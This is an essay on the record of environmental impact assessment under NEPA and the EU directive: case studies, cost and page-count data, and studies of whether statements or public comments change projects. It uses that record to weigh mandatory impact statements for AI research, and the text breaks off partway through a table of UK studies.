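# Mandatory Impact Statements for AI Research: What the Record of Environmental Impact Assessment Predicts

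## What an impact statement is and how environmental review works

An impact statement is a written account of a proposed activity's likely effects, required before anyone decides whether the activity goes ahead. Governments have required such statements for roads, dams and mines since 1970. More recently, some AI conferences and research funders have asked researchers for a similar account of the societal harms their work might lead to. Would AI researchers do different work if they had to write down those harms before they could publish or get a grant? The AI requirements are few and recent, so much of the evidence has to come from the environmental ones, which lawyers and planners have debated for half a century.

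Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is the general name for reviewing a project's environmental effects before approving it. The first national law of this kind was the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969 and President Richard Nixon signed on January 1, 1970. Other countries copied it. Morgan (2012), in *Environmental impact assessment*, searched a database of environmental law and found that 191 of the 193 members of the United Nations had a national law or a treaty commitment that mentioned EIA. The exceptions were South Sudan, which had joined the UN only months earlier, and North Korea. Some of the countries whose laws or treaties mentioned EIA still did not routinely review large projects. Congress had written an environmental policy into NEPA and required impact statements to hold agencies to it, but Morgan noted that the countries that adopted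 the statement tended to overlook the policy.

### Procedural duties

NEPA imposes a procedural duty on federal agencies. They must study, disclose and consider a project's effects, but the law does not dictate their decision. An agency can find that a project will ruin a wetland, publish the finding, consider it and build anyway. The Supreme Court said in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that NEPA "does not mandate particular results". The agency also does not have to pick the least damaging option, as Ruple, Pleune and Heiny explain in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* proposed writing the same principle into the statute.

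Unlike an impact statement, a licence requires an authority's agreement before a project can start, and the authority usually has a standard to apply. For example, filling a wetland in the United States takes a permit under the Clean Water Act, and the Army Corps of Engineers has to refuse it if some practicable alternative would do less damage to the aquatic ecosystem. Finishing a NEPA review neither grants nor denies approval, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* (2026). The power to approve generally comes from other statutes. The review and the permit are easy to confuse because the same project often needs both, and the agency may be unable to issue the permit until the review is done.

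A ban prohibits an activity regardless of what a study might find. A liability rule lets people act without permission or study, but makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards if a victim can show who caused it. A procedural duty applies before the harm, like a licence, but leaves the choice with the decision-maker.

NEPA was based on the expectation that officials who have to examine in public the damage a project would do will often decide to cause less of it. In the *Robertson* judgment the Supreme Court called the procedures "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision". People who have studied the record disagree about how far that prediction came true.

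### A road through a wetland

Suppose a county wants to build a four-mile bypass. The shortest route crosses a marsh, and federal highway money would pay for most of the work. That funding is enough for NEPA to apply, since the Act generally covers projects that federal agencies fund or permit as well as those they carry out themselves. (It would not cover a road on dry ground that the county paid for alone and that needed no federal permit.) The Federal Highway Administration therefore has to complete a review before it commits to the project.

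Its officials first check for a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that the agency has already judged not to have significant effects normally. GAO's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a study by Congress's audit office, gives examples including nesting platforms for wild birds and snow fences. Resurfacing the county's old road would probably qualify too, and the review would end there unless officials found extraordinary circumstances, some feature of the site that makes a usually harmless job risky. A new road through a marsh is unlikely to fit any such exclusion. The officials might still avoid a new review if an earlier one already covers the project. This step appears in *The NEPA Process* (2026), a flowchart from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees the Act.

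If the officials do not know whether the damage would be significant, they write an environmental assessment (EA), a shorter study meant mainly to answer that question. If the answer is no, the agency issues a finding of no significant impact and the review ends. The agency can also reach that finding by promising changes that bring the damage below the threshold. For example, the engineers might add culverts to keep water moving through the marsh and shift the line away from the nesting area. Practitioners call this a "mitigated" finding. Otherwise, the agency must write the full study, the environmental impact statement (EIS). If significant damage is obvious from the outset, the agency can skip the EA and start with the EIS.

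Work on an EIS begins with a public notice of intent, which describes the road and invites people to raise concerns or suggest other ways of moving the traffic. The agency then writes a draft. According to GAO's summary, the statement must describe the environment the project would affect, set out the alternatives and identify the one the agency prefers, present the effects of each, and identify the project's unavoidable harms. For the bypass, the alternatives might be a longer route around the marsh, a viaduct over it, or a wider version of the old road. The draft must also include a "no action" alternative, which describes what would happen to the marsh and the traffic if the county built nothing. Officials compare every other option with that one. It is the closest thing in the process to a counterfactual, but it does not show what the agency would have done without the review.

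Residents, environmental groups and other agencies then comment on the draft. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) comments on every draft EIS, and if it considers a project environmentally unsatisfactory, it has to refer the matter to CEQ. The highway officials answer the substantive comments in the final EIS. They may have to write a supplement if the route changes in a way that affects the environment or if important new information turns up. Finally, the agency issues a record of decision announcing its choice, which may still be the route through the marsh.

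The Department of Energy, one of the few agencies that kept cost figures, paid its contractors a median of $1.4 million per EIS between 2003 and 2012, GAO reported. In 2003, a task force estimated that an EIS typically cost $250,000 to $2 million across the government.

Much of this detail, including the comment period on the draft, came from rules that CEQ issued in 1978. CEQ rescinded its rules in February 2025 and confirmed the rescission in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Each agency now sets its own procedures within the statute, with guidance from CEQ. The exclusion, the EA and the EIS all remain, but the number of chances the public gets to comment on a given road depends more than before on which agency is in charge.

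### How many projects get a full study

Very few federal actions get a full impact statement. CEQ estimated, in figures GAO reported in 2014, that about 95% of NEPA reviews are categorical exclusions, under 5% are environmental assessments (EAs) and under 1% are full statements. The shares vary by agency. At the Department of Energy, 95% of 9,060 reviews over five years were exclusions. At the Forest Service, which plans a lot of logging and other work on the ground, 78% of 14,574 reviews were exclusions, 20% were EAs and 2% were full statements. Officials at both agencies told GAO that their systems miss some routine exclusions, so the true share of exclusions is probably higher. More recent data look similar. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), which analyzed the largest public collection of NEPA documents, found that 91% of energy-related reviews were exclusions. Larger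 solar projects were more likely to get the heavier kinds of review, as intended.

The yearly total is harder to determine because agencies do not routinely count exclusions or EAs. Ruple and colleagues estimate that 50,000 federal decisions a year involve NEPA. CEQ (2020) estimated that agencies apply exclusions alone to about 100,000 actions a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) gives a figure of more than 100,000 for all actions subject to the Act, at any level of review. The first estimate is hard to reconcile with the other two unless it omits a large share of routine exclusions.

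Full statements are easier to count because agencies file them with EPA, but the totals can include drafts. EPA counted 397 statements in 2012, of which 200 were drafts and 197 were final. Agencies published about 176 final statements a year between 2010 and 2019, by CEQ's count. Measured against 100,000 exclusions, that is fewer than two final statements per thousand, so the usual round figure of 1% is, if anything, too high.

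### The European version

The European Union adopted an EIA directive in 1985 and now uses a 2011 version, amended in 2014. A directive requires member states to achieve a result but lets each write its own law, so the details vary by country.

The first step is screening, which means deciding whether a project needs an assessment. Some projects always need one, such as new roads with four or more lanes that run for at least ten kilometres. For a second list of projects, national authorities decide by fixed thresholds, case by case, or by a mixture of the two. Koeman, in *Answers to the Questionnaire on behalf of the Council of State*, described how the Netherlands did this in about 2014. Dutch law had relied on thresholds until the European Court of Justice ruled against the country in 2009. After that, authorities also had to consider smaller projects whenever they could not rule out significant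 harm, for instance when a short bypass would cross a sensitive marsh. Thresholds still left gaps. A farmer who replaced a barn with one large enough to cross the threshold needed an assessment, but a farmer who added a second, smaller barn did not, even if the number of animals in the two barns together exceeded the threshold.

The developer then writes the report and submits it with the application for consent. In the Dutch system, Koeman explained, the authority could not deal with an application that lacked a required report. It published the report with a draft decision, and anyone could comment for six weeks. For complex projects, an independent body of experts, the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, also had to review the report. The authority could not decide unless the report could reasonably serve as a basis for the decision, and it had to show how it had taken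 account of the report, the experts' advice and the public's comments. Since the 2014 amendment, the directive has required the authority to reach a reasoned conclusion on the project's significant effects and to include that conclusion in any decision to grant consent.

This is still a procedural duty. An authority may approve a damaging road once it has read the report and given its reasons, unless another law prevents it. But the directive links the report to approval more closely than NEPA does, because the report is part of the application for consent.

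The main difference is who is responsible for the study. Under NEPA it is the agency, while in the EU the developer prepares the report and the authority examines it. American practice has moved somewhat towards the European model. Companies have long supplied analyses or paid for the contractors who write them, and CEQ's *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA)* records that Congress told agencies in 2023 to set up procedures for project sponsors to prepare EAs and EISs under agency supervision. The agency remains responsible for the result. Both arrangements risk bias, because a developer has an incentive to play down the harm and so does an agency that wants its own road built.

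### Statements for AI research

As in European environmental review, the people who want to do the work write the AI versions of the statement. One kind is the broader impact statement, a section of a paper on the possible societal consequences of the research, which the machine learning conference NeurIPS first required in 2020. The other kind is submitted with a grant application, and a panel reads it before the money is released. Proposals to borrow from environmental law are older than both. In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed that police departments publish "algorithmic impact statements", modelled on the EIS, before they adopt software that predicts crime. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed a similar assessment for public agencies in general in 2018. Both proposals concerned a government body about to use a particular system on particular people,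 which resembles the projects covered by environmental review much more than a research paper does. A conference that asks every author for a statement also lacks the screening step that spares most federal actions a full study.

The table compares the four arrangements. The NEPA entries reflect the amendments of December 2026, as described in Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). The AI entries describe the usual practice, since no statute prescribes it.

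| | Who writes it | Who reads it | Who can object | What follows a bad statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA (United States) | The federal agency, or the project's sponsor under its supervision | The deciding officials, other agencies, the public | Members of the public can comment; those who raised the issue in comments and allege direct harm can sue | A court can order the agency to correct the review, while the approval stays in force |
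| EIA directive (EU) | The developer | The authority that grants consent, environmental agencies, the public | The public can comment; people with a sufficient interest and environmental groups can go to court | The authority can demand more information or withhold consent; a court can overturn a consent |
| Statement in an AI paper | The paper's authors | Peer reviewers, then anyone who reads the paper | Reviewers, who can refer the paper for ethics review; outsiders have no formal route | Reviewers ask for changes; the conference rarely rejects the paper |
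| Statement in a grant application | The applicants | A panel that the funder or university appoints | The panel; outsiders usually never see the statement | The panel asks for changes, and under the stricter schemes the money waits until it is satisfied |

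## The view that preparing a statement improves the project

Defenders of the procedural duty argue that it often changes a project before the agency publishes its final statement. The planners of a road, for example, may change it because they had to find out what it would damage, because they want to avoid a longer review, because they have biologists in the office, or because a local resident told them about a better route. In the defenders' view, critics overlook these earlier changes when they say an agency can ignore the study because it may still build the road after publishing it. Michael Gerrard, an environmental lawyer who teaches at Columbia Law School, made a large part of this argument in *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom* (2009).

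### Learning of an obstacle early

In the example of the county's bypass, someone has to survey the marsh before anyone can write about it. Suppose the surveyor finds a nesting bird protected by the Endangered Species Act, which, unlike NEPA, can stop a project. If the engineers hear about the bird in the first few months, the route is still a line on a map, and they can move it with some redrafting. If they hear about it after the county has bought the land, they face a redesign or a long negotiation with the wildlife agency. So they move the route early. The final statement describes a road that misses the nests, and its readers may never learn that the county once planned a different route.

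In this example the threat comes from the Endangered Species Act. NEPA gets the information to the engineers before it becomes expensive to act on. That is valuable, but it does much less for a harm that no other law restricts, because the engineers then learn about the marsh but have no legal reason to change the plan.

### Avoiding the full study

Another incentive comes from the difference in how long each level of review takes. A categorical exclusion takes an agency days or weeks, according to Clean Air Task Force, and an environmental assessment (EA) now has a one-year limit. Full statements have taken much longer. *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction* (Ruple and Capone 2016) reports that those for oil and gas fields in four western states took 1,618 days on average, or nearly four and a half years.

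An agency that expects to need a full statement therefore has a reason to identify which harms make its project's impact significant. Often there are only one or two, and fixing them is enough for a mitigated finding, as with the culverts and the shifted line on the bypass. Gerrard called this the "tourniquet effect". The agency changed the bypass to save itself years of work, but the changes also benefited the marsh.

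However, the incentive is strongest for projects slightly over the threshold. The designers of a project with ten serious harms gain nothing by fixing two, because the project would still be over the threshold. Once a project is under it, its designers have no further reason to reduce the remaining harms.

Other ways of escaping a review do nothing for the environment, such as the Dutch farmer's second barn. The legal scholar Brad Karkkainen has pointed to the same incentive to design projects to avoid the full statement. *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, raises the worse possibility that an agency will avoid work that triggers a full study even when the work would do good, such as thinning a forest to reduce the risk of fire.

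### Hiring specialists

NEPA also changed whom agencies employ. Civil engineers who build dams cannot write a credible account of how a dam affects salmon, so their agency has to hire fisheries biologists. The biologists then sit in meetings where their colleagues discuss the site and height of the dam. Most people who train as fisheries biologists care about fish, and they will argue for protecting them whether or not a statement is due.

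Serge Taylor made this argument in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a book about the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. In Legal Planet's account, the new staff hired to write the statements can shift an agency's culture towards caring more about environmental harm. If so, the duty could work even if the statements were mediocre and persuaded nobody, provided that the agency needed biologists to write them.

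This is probably the hardest of the effects to measure. A biologist's influence is spread over many projects and years, and there is no earlier version of the agency to compare with the later one. The effect also depends on the biologist being on staff, and agencies now rely heavily on outside firms for this work. In a 2026 survey by the National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP), practitioners rated information from contractors as the most important factor in speeding up NEPA decisions. A contractor's biologist may write an excellent chapter on fish, but will not be there to influence the agency's later projects once the contract ends.

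### Hearing from outsiders

The last way that preparing a statement can improve a project is through public comment. The agency publishes a draft, and some readers who know the site notice a harm it leaves out or an option nobody considered. The agency must answer substantive comments in the final statement, either by explaining why the commenter is wrong or by changing something, and sometimes the change is easier.

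In July 2004 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) office in Price, Utah, published a draft land plan that failed to consider four areas for special protection. BLM, which manages most federal rangeland, called the omission inadvertent. Commenters sent information that strengthened the case for considering the four areas, and the agency wrote a supplement to cover them. Ruple and Capone found a hint that drafts need such repairs more often when agencies hurry. Of the sixteen plans they studied, three needed a supplement to repair a defect, and two of those were among the three with the fastest drafts. Those three drafts took 977 days on average, against 1,420 for the others, but the finished plans came out about a year later. Three cases are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that commenters catch real mistakes.

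A larger change came at Lava Ridge, a proposed wind farm in southern Idaho. The developer asked for up to 400 turbines as tall as 740 feet, and the project would have disturbed more than 9,000 acres. In its final statement, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) preferred a version with 241 turbines, a limit of 660 feet and about half the disturbed land. *BLM says final Lava Ridge EIS reflects community feedback* (Wyoming Public Media, 2024) reports that the agency said its choice reflected the public's comments, but that critics of the project were still sceptical. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the cut the comments caused, since a developer who expects to lose turbines in the review can ask for more than it needs.

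### Writers and readers

Gerrard claims that impact statements affect the people who write them more than the people who read them. For example, the official who signs the record of decision may skim a summary, but the engineer who had to work out where the water would go has spent months thinking about the marsh while the design could still change.

Hansen and colleagues (2013) offer some support for this view. They examined how statements influenced regulatory agencies' decisions and found that the document itself had little effect on the final decisions, but that the working group formed to prepare it did affect them. Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, describe the Hansen study as the only one of its kind.

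If Gerrard is right, the statement should be written by the people who control the design, which in practice often means the developer. A consultant who joins at the end will learn plenty about the marsh but be unable to move the road. However, a developer's account of its own project is hard to trust. Dresner and Gilbert (1999), in *Decision-making Processes for Projects Requiring Environmental Impact Assessment*, interviewed people involved in decisions about major installations in six western European countries, where developers write the reports, and heard complaints that the assessments lacked independence. The arrangement that teaches the designer most may therefore give the public the least reliable document. That trade-off is worth accepting if the benefit comes mainly from writing the statement, but not if it comes from reading it.

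### When the changes happen

If preparing a statement is what changes projects, as Gerrard claims, most changes should come before the statement is finished, and researchers can check whether they do.

The European evidence fits this view. Barker and Wood (1999), in *An evaluation of EIA system performance in eight EU countries*, studied assessments in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom. They found that several projects had changed as a result of the assessment, and Gerrard, drawing on their study, reported that most of the changes came before the developer applied for consent. They also found that the share of satisfactory reports rose from 50% in 1990–1991 to 71% in 1994–1996, while the number and importance of the changes to projects showed no trend. One would expect this pattern if the benefit comes from having to think about the harms and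 owes little to the quality of the report, but one would also expect it if the assessments were not causing the changes.

Ruple and Capone studied all sixteen land plans in Colorado, Montana, Utah and Wyoming that BLM revised with a full statement between 2004 and 2014. Such a plan works rather like zoning for an area of up to several million acres. It settles, for a decade or more, where people may drill, graze cattle or drive off the roads. For each revision, the researchers recorded conditions under the old plan, the proposal in the draft statement, the preferred option in the final statement, and the plan that BLM approved. The averages for five of their measures were as follows.

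| Average acres per plan | Old plan | Approved plan | Change by the draft | Change after the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to cross-country driving | 616,202 | 205,709 | −408,564 | −1,929 |
| Open to drilling on standard terms | 567,856 | 421,125 | −93,409 | −53,322 |
| Drilling allowed, but no wells or equipment on the surface | 209,533 | 359,017 | +100,924 | +48,560 |
| Closed to oil and gas leasing | 171,845 | 245,063 | +46,267 | +26,952 |
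| Areas of critical environmental concern | 73,292 | 60,269 | +1,045 | −14,069 |

The draft already contained almost all of the cut in off-road driving and roughly two-thirds of the new limits on drilling. These restrictions did not appear to reduce drilling or employment much, since the expected number of wells rose by 2% and the expected number of jobs by 8%, though neither change was statistically significant. One reason is that drillers can now reach oil and gas under a protected area from a pad outside it.

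The bottom row is hard to square with this view, because the amount of land with a special conservation label shrank after the draft came out. Most of that fall was in Utah, where the state government opposes the label and said so in its comments. Ruple and Capone suspect that BLM cut the acreage partly in response. The agency often protected the same land by other means, so the loss may be smaller than it looks. Comments come from people who want more drilling as well as from people who want less, so a change made in response to comments may not be an improvement.

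The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the changes suggests. Ruple and Capone tested fourteen measures without correcting for the number of tests, and with that many, a result can easily appear significant by chance. The simplest correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0036, which only the cut in off-road driving (p = 0.0026) would meet. Ruple and Capone called the work exploratory. The funders included the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, but had no part in the design or analysis.

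In *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate* (2016), Ruple and Capone found a different pattern for individual oil and gas projects in the same four states than they had for land plans. The reductions in harm came mainly between the draft and the final statement. Emissions of soot, dust and nitrogen oxides fell by 23% or more, whereas the land plans had hardly changed air pollution. Reductions tended to be larger when the statement considered more alternatives.

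Drilling projects probably change so late because the company has already designed its plan when it comes to BLM, and the draft may be the first time anyone outside the company challenges it in detail. BLM draws up its own land plans, so its planners and analysts can work together from the start. If this explanation is right, Gerrard's claim holds best where the people doing the study also control the design.

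### Whether comments change anything

Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of comments, *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*. They examined 108 full statements from a 22-year period and recorded whether the agency changed its decision after the public commented, and what reason it gave. They concluded that comments led to substantive changes in 62% of cases. Agencies changed the alternatives under consideration in 78 of the 108 cases and credited comments in 69 of those. They changed their mitigation plans in 45 cases and credited comments in all of them.

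The abstract gives two figures for the most dramatic kind of change, a switch to a new preferred alternative, and they cannot both be right for the same set of statements. It puts the share at 11%, but it also says that agencies switched in 21 of 104 statements, or 20%, and credited comments in all 21. The 62% for any substantive change is also lower than the 64% for changes to alternatives alone, presumably because some of the altered alternatives did not count as a change to the decision. It is reasonable to conclude that well over half of these projects changed in some way after comments, and that between a tenth and a fifth ended up with a different preferred option.

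Ulibarri and colleagues used a different method and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They took 27 water and energy projects in California with final statements from 2012 to 2017, and trained a neural network to sort each sentence into one of seven topics, including water, air, habitat and climate change. They then compared the share of the text on each topic in the draft, the public's comments and the final statement. They reasoned that if agencies were taking comments seriously, more of the final statement should be about the topics the public had raised. The comments often stressed different topics from the draft, but the balance of topics in the final statement was almost the same as in the draft, and none of the shifts was statistically distinguishable from zero.

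These two results conflict less than they seem to. Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledged that their method would miss even a complete reversal of a conclusion if the number of words spent on it stayed the same, although they saw no such reversals in the documents they read by hand. At Lava Ridge, for example, BLM could drop 159 turbines without changing the share of the statement that dealt with birds. Stava and colleagues came closer to measuring whether the project changed, which is the more important question.

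Ulibarri and colleagues also gave two explanations for their result that fit Gerrard's view. Agencies ask the public what to study before they write the draft, so the draft may already reflect what people care about. And after almost fifty years of NEPA, the officials and consultants who write statements know roughly what the objections will be and answer them in advance. The researchers often saw statements that mentioned ten or more early alternatives, most of which had been dropped before the public had a draft to comment on. This doesn't show whether the dropped alternatives were better or worse for the environment. The researchers also thought that many of the drafts seriously considered only one or two options.

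Who comments also matters. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* summarizes research on 21 rules that EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016, in which about 1,000 organized letter campaigns produced no substantive changes. The finding concerns regulations, but it probably applies to construction projects too. The engineers already know that people dislike the bypass, so they learn nothing new from ten thousand copies of a letter opposing it, but they might move the road after reading one hydrologist's letter about where the spring floods go.

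### How far to trust the evidence

The main weakness of Stava and colleagues' study is that it relies on the agencies' own explanations for changes. An agency has good reasons to credit public comments, because it must show that it considered them and because crediting them looks better than admitting that its first design was poor or that it feared being sued. The agencies credited comments for all 45 changes to mitigation, but staff biologists probably thought of some of those changes first. This makes comments look more influential than they are. It doesn't necessarily inflate the effect of the whole process, since a biologist who was there because of NEPA is also part of that process. Stava, Emerson and colleagues also wrote in a newspaper article that they undertook the study to assess the claim that public comments waste time.

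One way around the problem is to compare texts and ignore the stated reasons. *DOCKET* (2026) does this for federal regulations. The researchers used a language model to examine 1,000 pairs, each matching a public comment with a provision that the agency changed or added before issuing the final rule. In 13.8% of the pairs the agency had used wording from the comment, and in another 15.8% it had addressed the commenter's concern in its own words. In 35.4% it had rejected the suggestion, and in the rest the comment and the provision shared only a topic. A person checked the cases of borrowed wording and confirmed 80% of them. Most of the comments therefore showed no sign of having caused the change they were paired with. This is compatible with Stava and colleagues' much higher figure, because a project may draw hundreds of comments and one good comment is enough to change it.

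Second, nearly all these studies cover full statements, which only the largest and most contested projects get. Those projects have the most harm to remove and attract the best-informed critics, so the share that changes after comments is probably far higher than it would be for an ordinary culvert or fence. Applying the 62% figure to NEPA in general would therefore probably overestimate the effect of comments. The same studies underestimate the tourniquet effect, because a sample of full statements leaves out projects that designers cleaned up to avoid one and roads that planners moved before announcing them. If Gerrard is right about where the benefit lies, researchers have mostly studied the projects least likely to show it.

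The most serious problem is that no study observes what would have happened to the same project without the requirement. Researchers compare an early version of a project with a later one and see that the later one does less damage, but other things changed in between. Clean air and endangered species laws applied to the same projects. All sixteen land plans cited the protection of sensitive or threatened species as a reason for restrictions, and Ruple and Capone suspected that the Endangered Species Act was responsible for much of the improvement. Drilling technology also improved, so companies needed fewer pads and roads. The new land plans were compared with old ones, sometimes many years out of date, and a separate law required BLM to keep its plans up to date and to involve the public in doing so. Any general shift towards conservation over those years would be counted as an effect of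 the statement. Developers who pad their first proposals add to the error, and all of these factors make NEPA look more effective than it is.

Anticipation has the opposite effect and makes the measured improvement too small. Planners who have been through several reviews propose a cleaner project at the outset, so the early version already contains some of the benefit. Nobody knows how large either error is. In the NAEP survey, practitioners broadly accepted that complying with NEPA had benefits but disputed whether the reductions in harm came from NEPA or from other laws. The Department of the Interior (2026), which includes BLM, acknowledged that little quantifiable information exists on the costs and benefits of its NEPA reviews.

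The closest thing to a counterfactual comes from a 2005 law that let BLM use a categorical exclusion to approve some oil and gas wells in already developed fields. The agency used these exclusions for about 28% of the wells it permitted nationally from 2006 to 2008, which made it possible to compare similar activities under lighter and heavier review. *NEPA and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 Statutory Categorical Exclusions* (Capone and Ruple, 2017) made that comparison across 189 decisions. Full statements reduced harm more than EAs or exclusions did, according to the summary in the Stegner Center's *Agency Action & Permitting Publications*. (Ruple is a fellow of the center.) But the level of review was not random. Big new fields get full statements, and they have more harm to remove than one more well on an existing pad, so the comparison probably exaggerates what the full statement achieved.

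Projects probably change while agencies and developers prepare statements, usually in ways that reduce damage, with a good part of the change coming early. Nobody knows how much of this change the duty to prepare a statement caused, and the studies would look much the same whether the true share were a fifth or four-fifths. Cashmore and colleagues (2004), reviewing the wider literature, thought that EIA had so far delivered less in practice than in theory. Some of the effect may also depend on the threat of a lawsuit. Whether the predictions in the statements were accurate is a separate question.

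### What each mechanism needs

None of these effects follows automatically from telling someone to write a statement. Each depends on something in the surroundings.

- To steer around an obstacle early, designers need an unfinished design. They also need an obstacle, which usually means another law or rule that would stop or delay the project later.
- The tourniquet effect needs a costlier review to avoid. There has to be a threshold, and a project has to be able to get under it by dropping one or two harms. If every project gets the same review, cleaning one up saves no time.
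- Specialists have to work inside the organisation, long enough to take part in design decisions and with enough standing that their colleagues listen.
- Public comments help when informed commenters see a draft while it can still change. They need to know something the designers do not, and somebody has to be obliged to answer them.

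## The view that statements are mostly paperwork

Critics of the procedural duty doubt that agencies and developers often meet those conditions. They say an agency picks its project first, then writes the statement to defend it. On this view, the county would build its bypass across the marsh with or without a study, and the study would only delay it by some years. Both developers and environmentalists complain about NEPA, developers because they say it imposes paralysing costs and environmentalists because they consider it toothless. Mallett, in *Backdoor NEPA Proceduralization*, thinks both are arguably right.

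### The early critics

The first statements gave people good reason to suspect that they were mostly paperwork. Soon after NEPA took effect, highway departments wrote hundreds of them for roads that were already in development. CEQ's figures from 1971 show that most were under 15 pages and fewer than 2% were over 85. Probably few of those roads were moved as a result.

Joseph Sax, a law professor who had championed citizens' right to sue over environmental damage, attacked the idea behind impact statements in *The (Unhappy) Truth About NEPA* (1973). Sax knew of no solid evidence that officials make better decisions when they have to write out their findings and reasons. He argued that agencies do what their legislature funds and stay loyal to their traditional friends, and that the experts they employ do not undermine them. If so, a biologist hired by dam-builders will learn to write statements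 that let the dam go ahead. Janis reported in *The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, written when the Act was five years old, that Sax had concluded the procedural reform achieved nothing except more paperwork.

Janis's own analysis helps explain how that could happen. An agency first investigates, predicting the effects of the project and its alternatives, and then balances, deciding how much those effects should count against the project's benefits. Courts enforced the investigation strictly and mostly left the balancing alone. In 1972, for example, a federal court in New York made a commission go through the required steps even though the commission seemed likely to reach the same result. Once the commission had done so, Judge Henry Friendly questioned whether much remained for a court to review. Apart from the Atomic Energy Commission, no agency had developed criteria for judging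 how significant a harm was. Senator Edmund Muskie had expected environmental agencies to put pressure on the agencies that build things, but the environmental agencies could only comment, and Janis judged that their comments had little effect.

Andrews (1976) reported in *NEPA in Practice* that nearly all federal agencies had put their effort into producing statements and very little into the environmental policy that Congress had written into the same Act. This partly supports the critics, but Andrews also thought that NEPA had been very effective as an administrative reform.

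Two later papers argued that requiring impact statements did harm. Eugene Bardach and Lucian Pugliaresi, in *The Environmental-Impact Statement vs. the Real World* (1977), pointed out that an agency's opponents will search the statement for mistakes. Its writers therefore mention every effect they can think of and avoid frank judgments about which ones matter, which are what a decision-maker needs most. Sally Fairfax, in *A Disaster in the Environmental Movement* (1978), thought that courts and agencies had already been widening citizens' role in decisions before NEPA, and that the Act diverted the environmental movement's lawyers and money into disputes about documents.

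People who call impact statements paperwork often combine several complaints: that nobody reads the statements, that they change nothing, or that the changes are not worth the cost. None of these implies the others, and each calls for different evidence and a different reply. Engineers may move a planned road away from a marsh while preparing a statement, even if nobody reads the finished document. The route may also stay the same after a statement that was widely read, and moving it fifty yards may cost more than the benefit to the marsh is worth.

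### Why statements grow long

Karkkainen (2002), in *Toward a smarter NEPA*, argued that statements are long because they consist largely of predictions, which are inexact. If a highway agency says that a marsh will hold its water level for twenty years, an opponent can probably find a hydrologist who disagrees, or name a species that the agency left out. The agency cannot prove its forecast, but it can show that it considered the objections by adding a section on the species and an appendix on the hydrology. Each addition costs little compared with losing a lawsuit, and nobody involved gains much by cutting one. After a few years, the official choosing a route gets a very large document in which the few pages relevant to the choice are hard to find. Karkkainen called such documents costly and uninformative.

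The Act makes this worse by not requiring anyone to check the predictions later. An agency gets no credit when its predictions come true, so it has more reason to make a forecast defensible than accurate. The lack of follow-up also weakens the case for mitigated findings, since nobody has to find out whether the promised culverts worked. Karkkainen wanted agencies to rely less on forecasts, and to monitor projects after approval and adjust them.

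Page counts fit this account. In 556 final statements from roughly the 2010s, the main text averaged 673 pages and the appendices another 1,020.

Statements have grown longer partly because agencies now write them mainly for their largest and most disputed projects, which would need more pages under any system. CEQ reported 1,776 statements in 1976, agencies completed only 577 in 1984, and the number has since fallen below 200 a year. Many of the 15-page statements of 1971 covered ordinary roads that would get a shorter review today. But even a very large project doesn't obviously need 1,700 pages, and Karkkainen's explanation accounts for the excess better than the alternatives.

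In 1978 CEQ tried to stop the growth by recommending a limit of 150 pages, but the average main text grew to more than four times that. In 2023 Congress wrote the limit into the Act, allowing 300 pages for extraordinarily complex projects. Neither limit counts appendices, which already held most of the pages, so an agency that fears a lawsuit can comply by moving material such as its hydrology chapter into them. The limit may still help officials who read only the main text, but it doesn't reduce the fear of lawsuits that made the statements so long.

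### Whether anyone reads them

The best evidence on readers comes from Britain, where a local planning officer uses the developer's report to advise on whether to grant consent. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, reviewed this research and found that decision-makers rarely read a whole report. In a 2002 survey by Gwilliam, decision-makers thought the report was too long in 44% of cases. When asked what kept them from reading more, 41% mentioned time and 46% mentioned their own lack of technical expertise. Shorter reports would help with the lack of time but do little about the lack of expertise.

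Many officers also distrust what they do read, because the developer paid for it. Officers gave the report slightly less weight than consultation, in which outside bodies and the public respond to the report and the planning application. They listened most to interest groups and local campaigners, ahead of the government's technical agencies. They asked developers for further information in about 70% of cases, even though they rated most reports adequate.

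So the claim that statements go largely unread is close to true of the officials who decide, but this matters less than critics suppose. As Gerrard points out, writing the statement may already have changed the design. A report can also reach an official through other people. If a bird society reads the chapter on nesting and writes an angry two-page letter about it, the planning officer reads the letter. This depends on someone outside the agency having the time and knowledge to get through the report, and fewer people can do that when it runs to 1,700 pages.

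### Whether they change decisions

Cashmore and colleagues concluded that EIA plays a limited role both in decisions to grant consent and in the design of projects. They attributed this mainly to the developer submitting the report as a separate document, while the design and the official's decision proceed independently of it. The table lists the twelve studies they relied on. Most of the percentages are shares of cases or of respondents.

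| Study | Sample | Influence on consent | Influence on design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobus and Lee 1993, UK | 22 reports, 19 questionnaires | Important 55%, very important 0% | Minor changes 47%, major changes 11% |
| Lee et al. 1994, UK | 47 projects, including the previous study's | Important 44% | Modified 51% |
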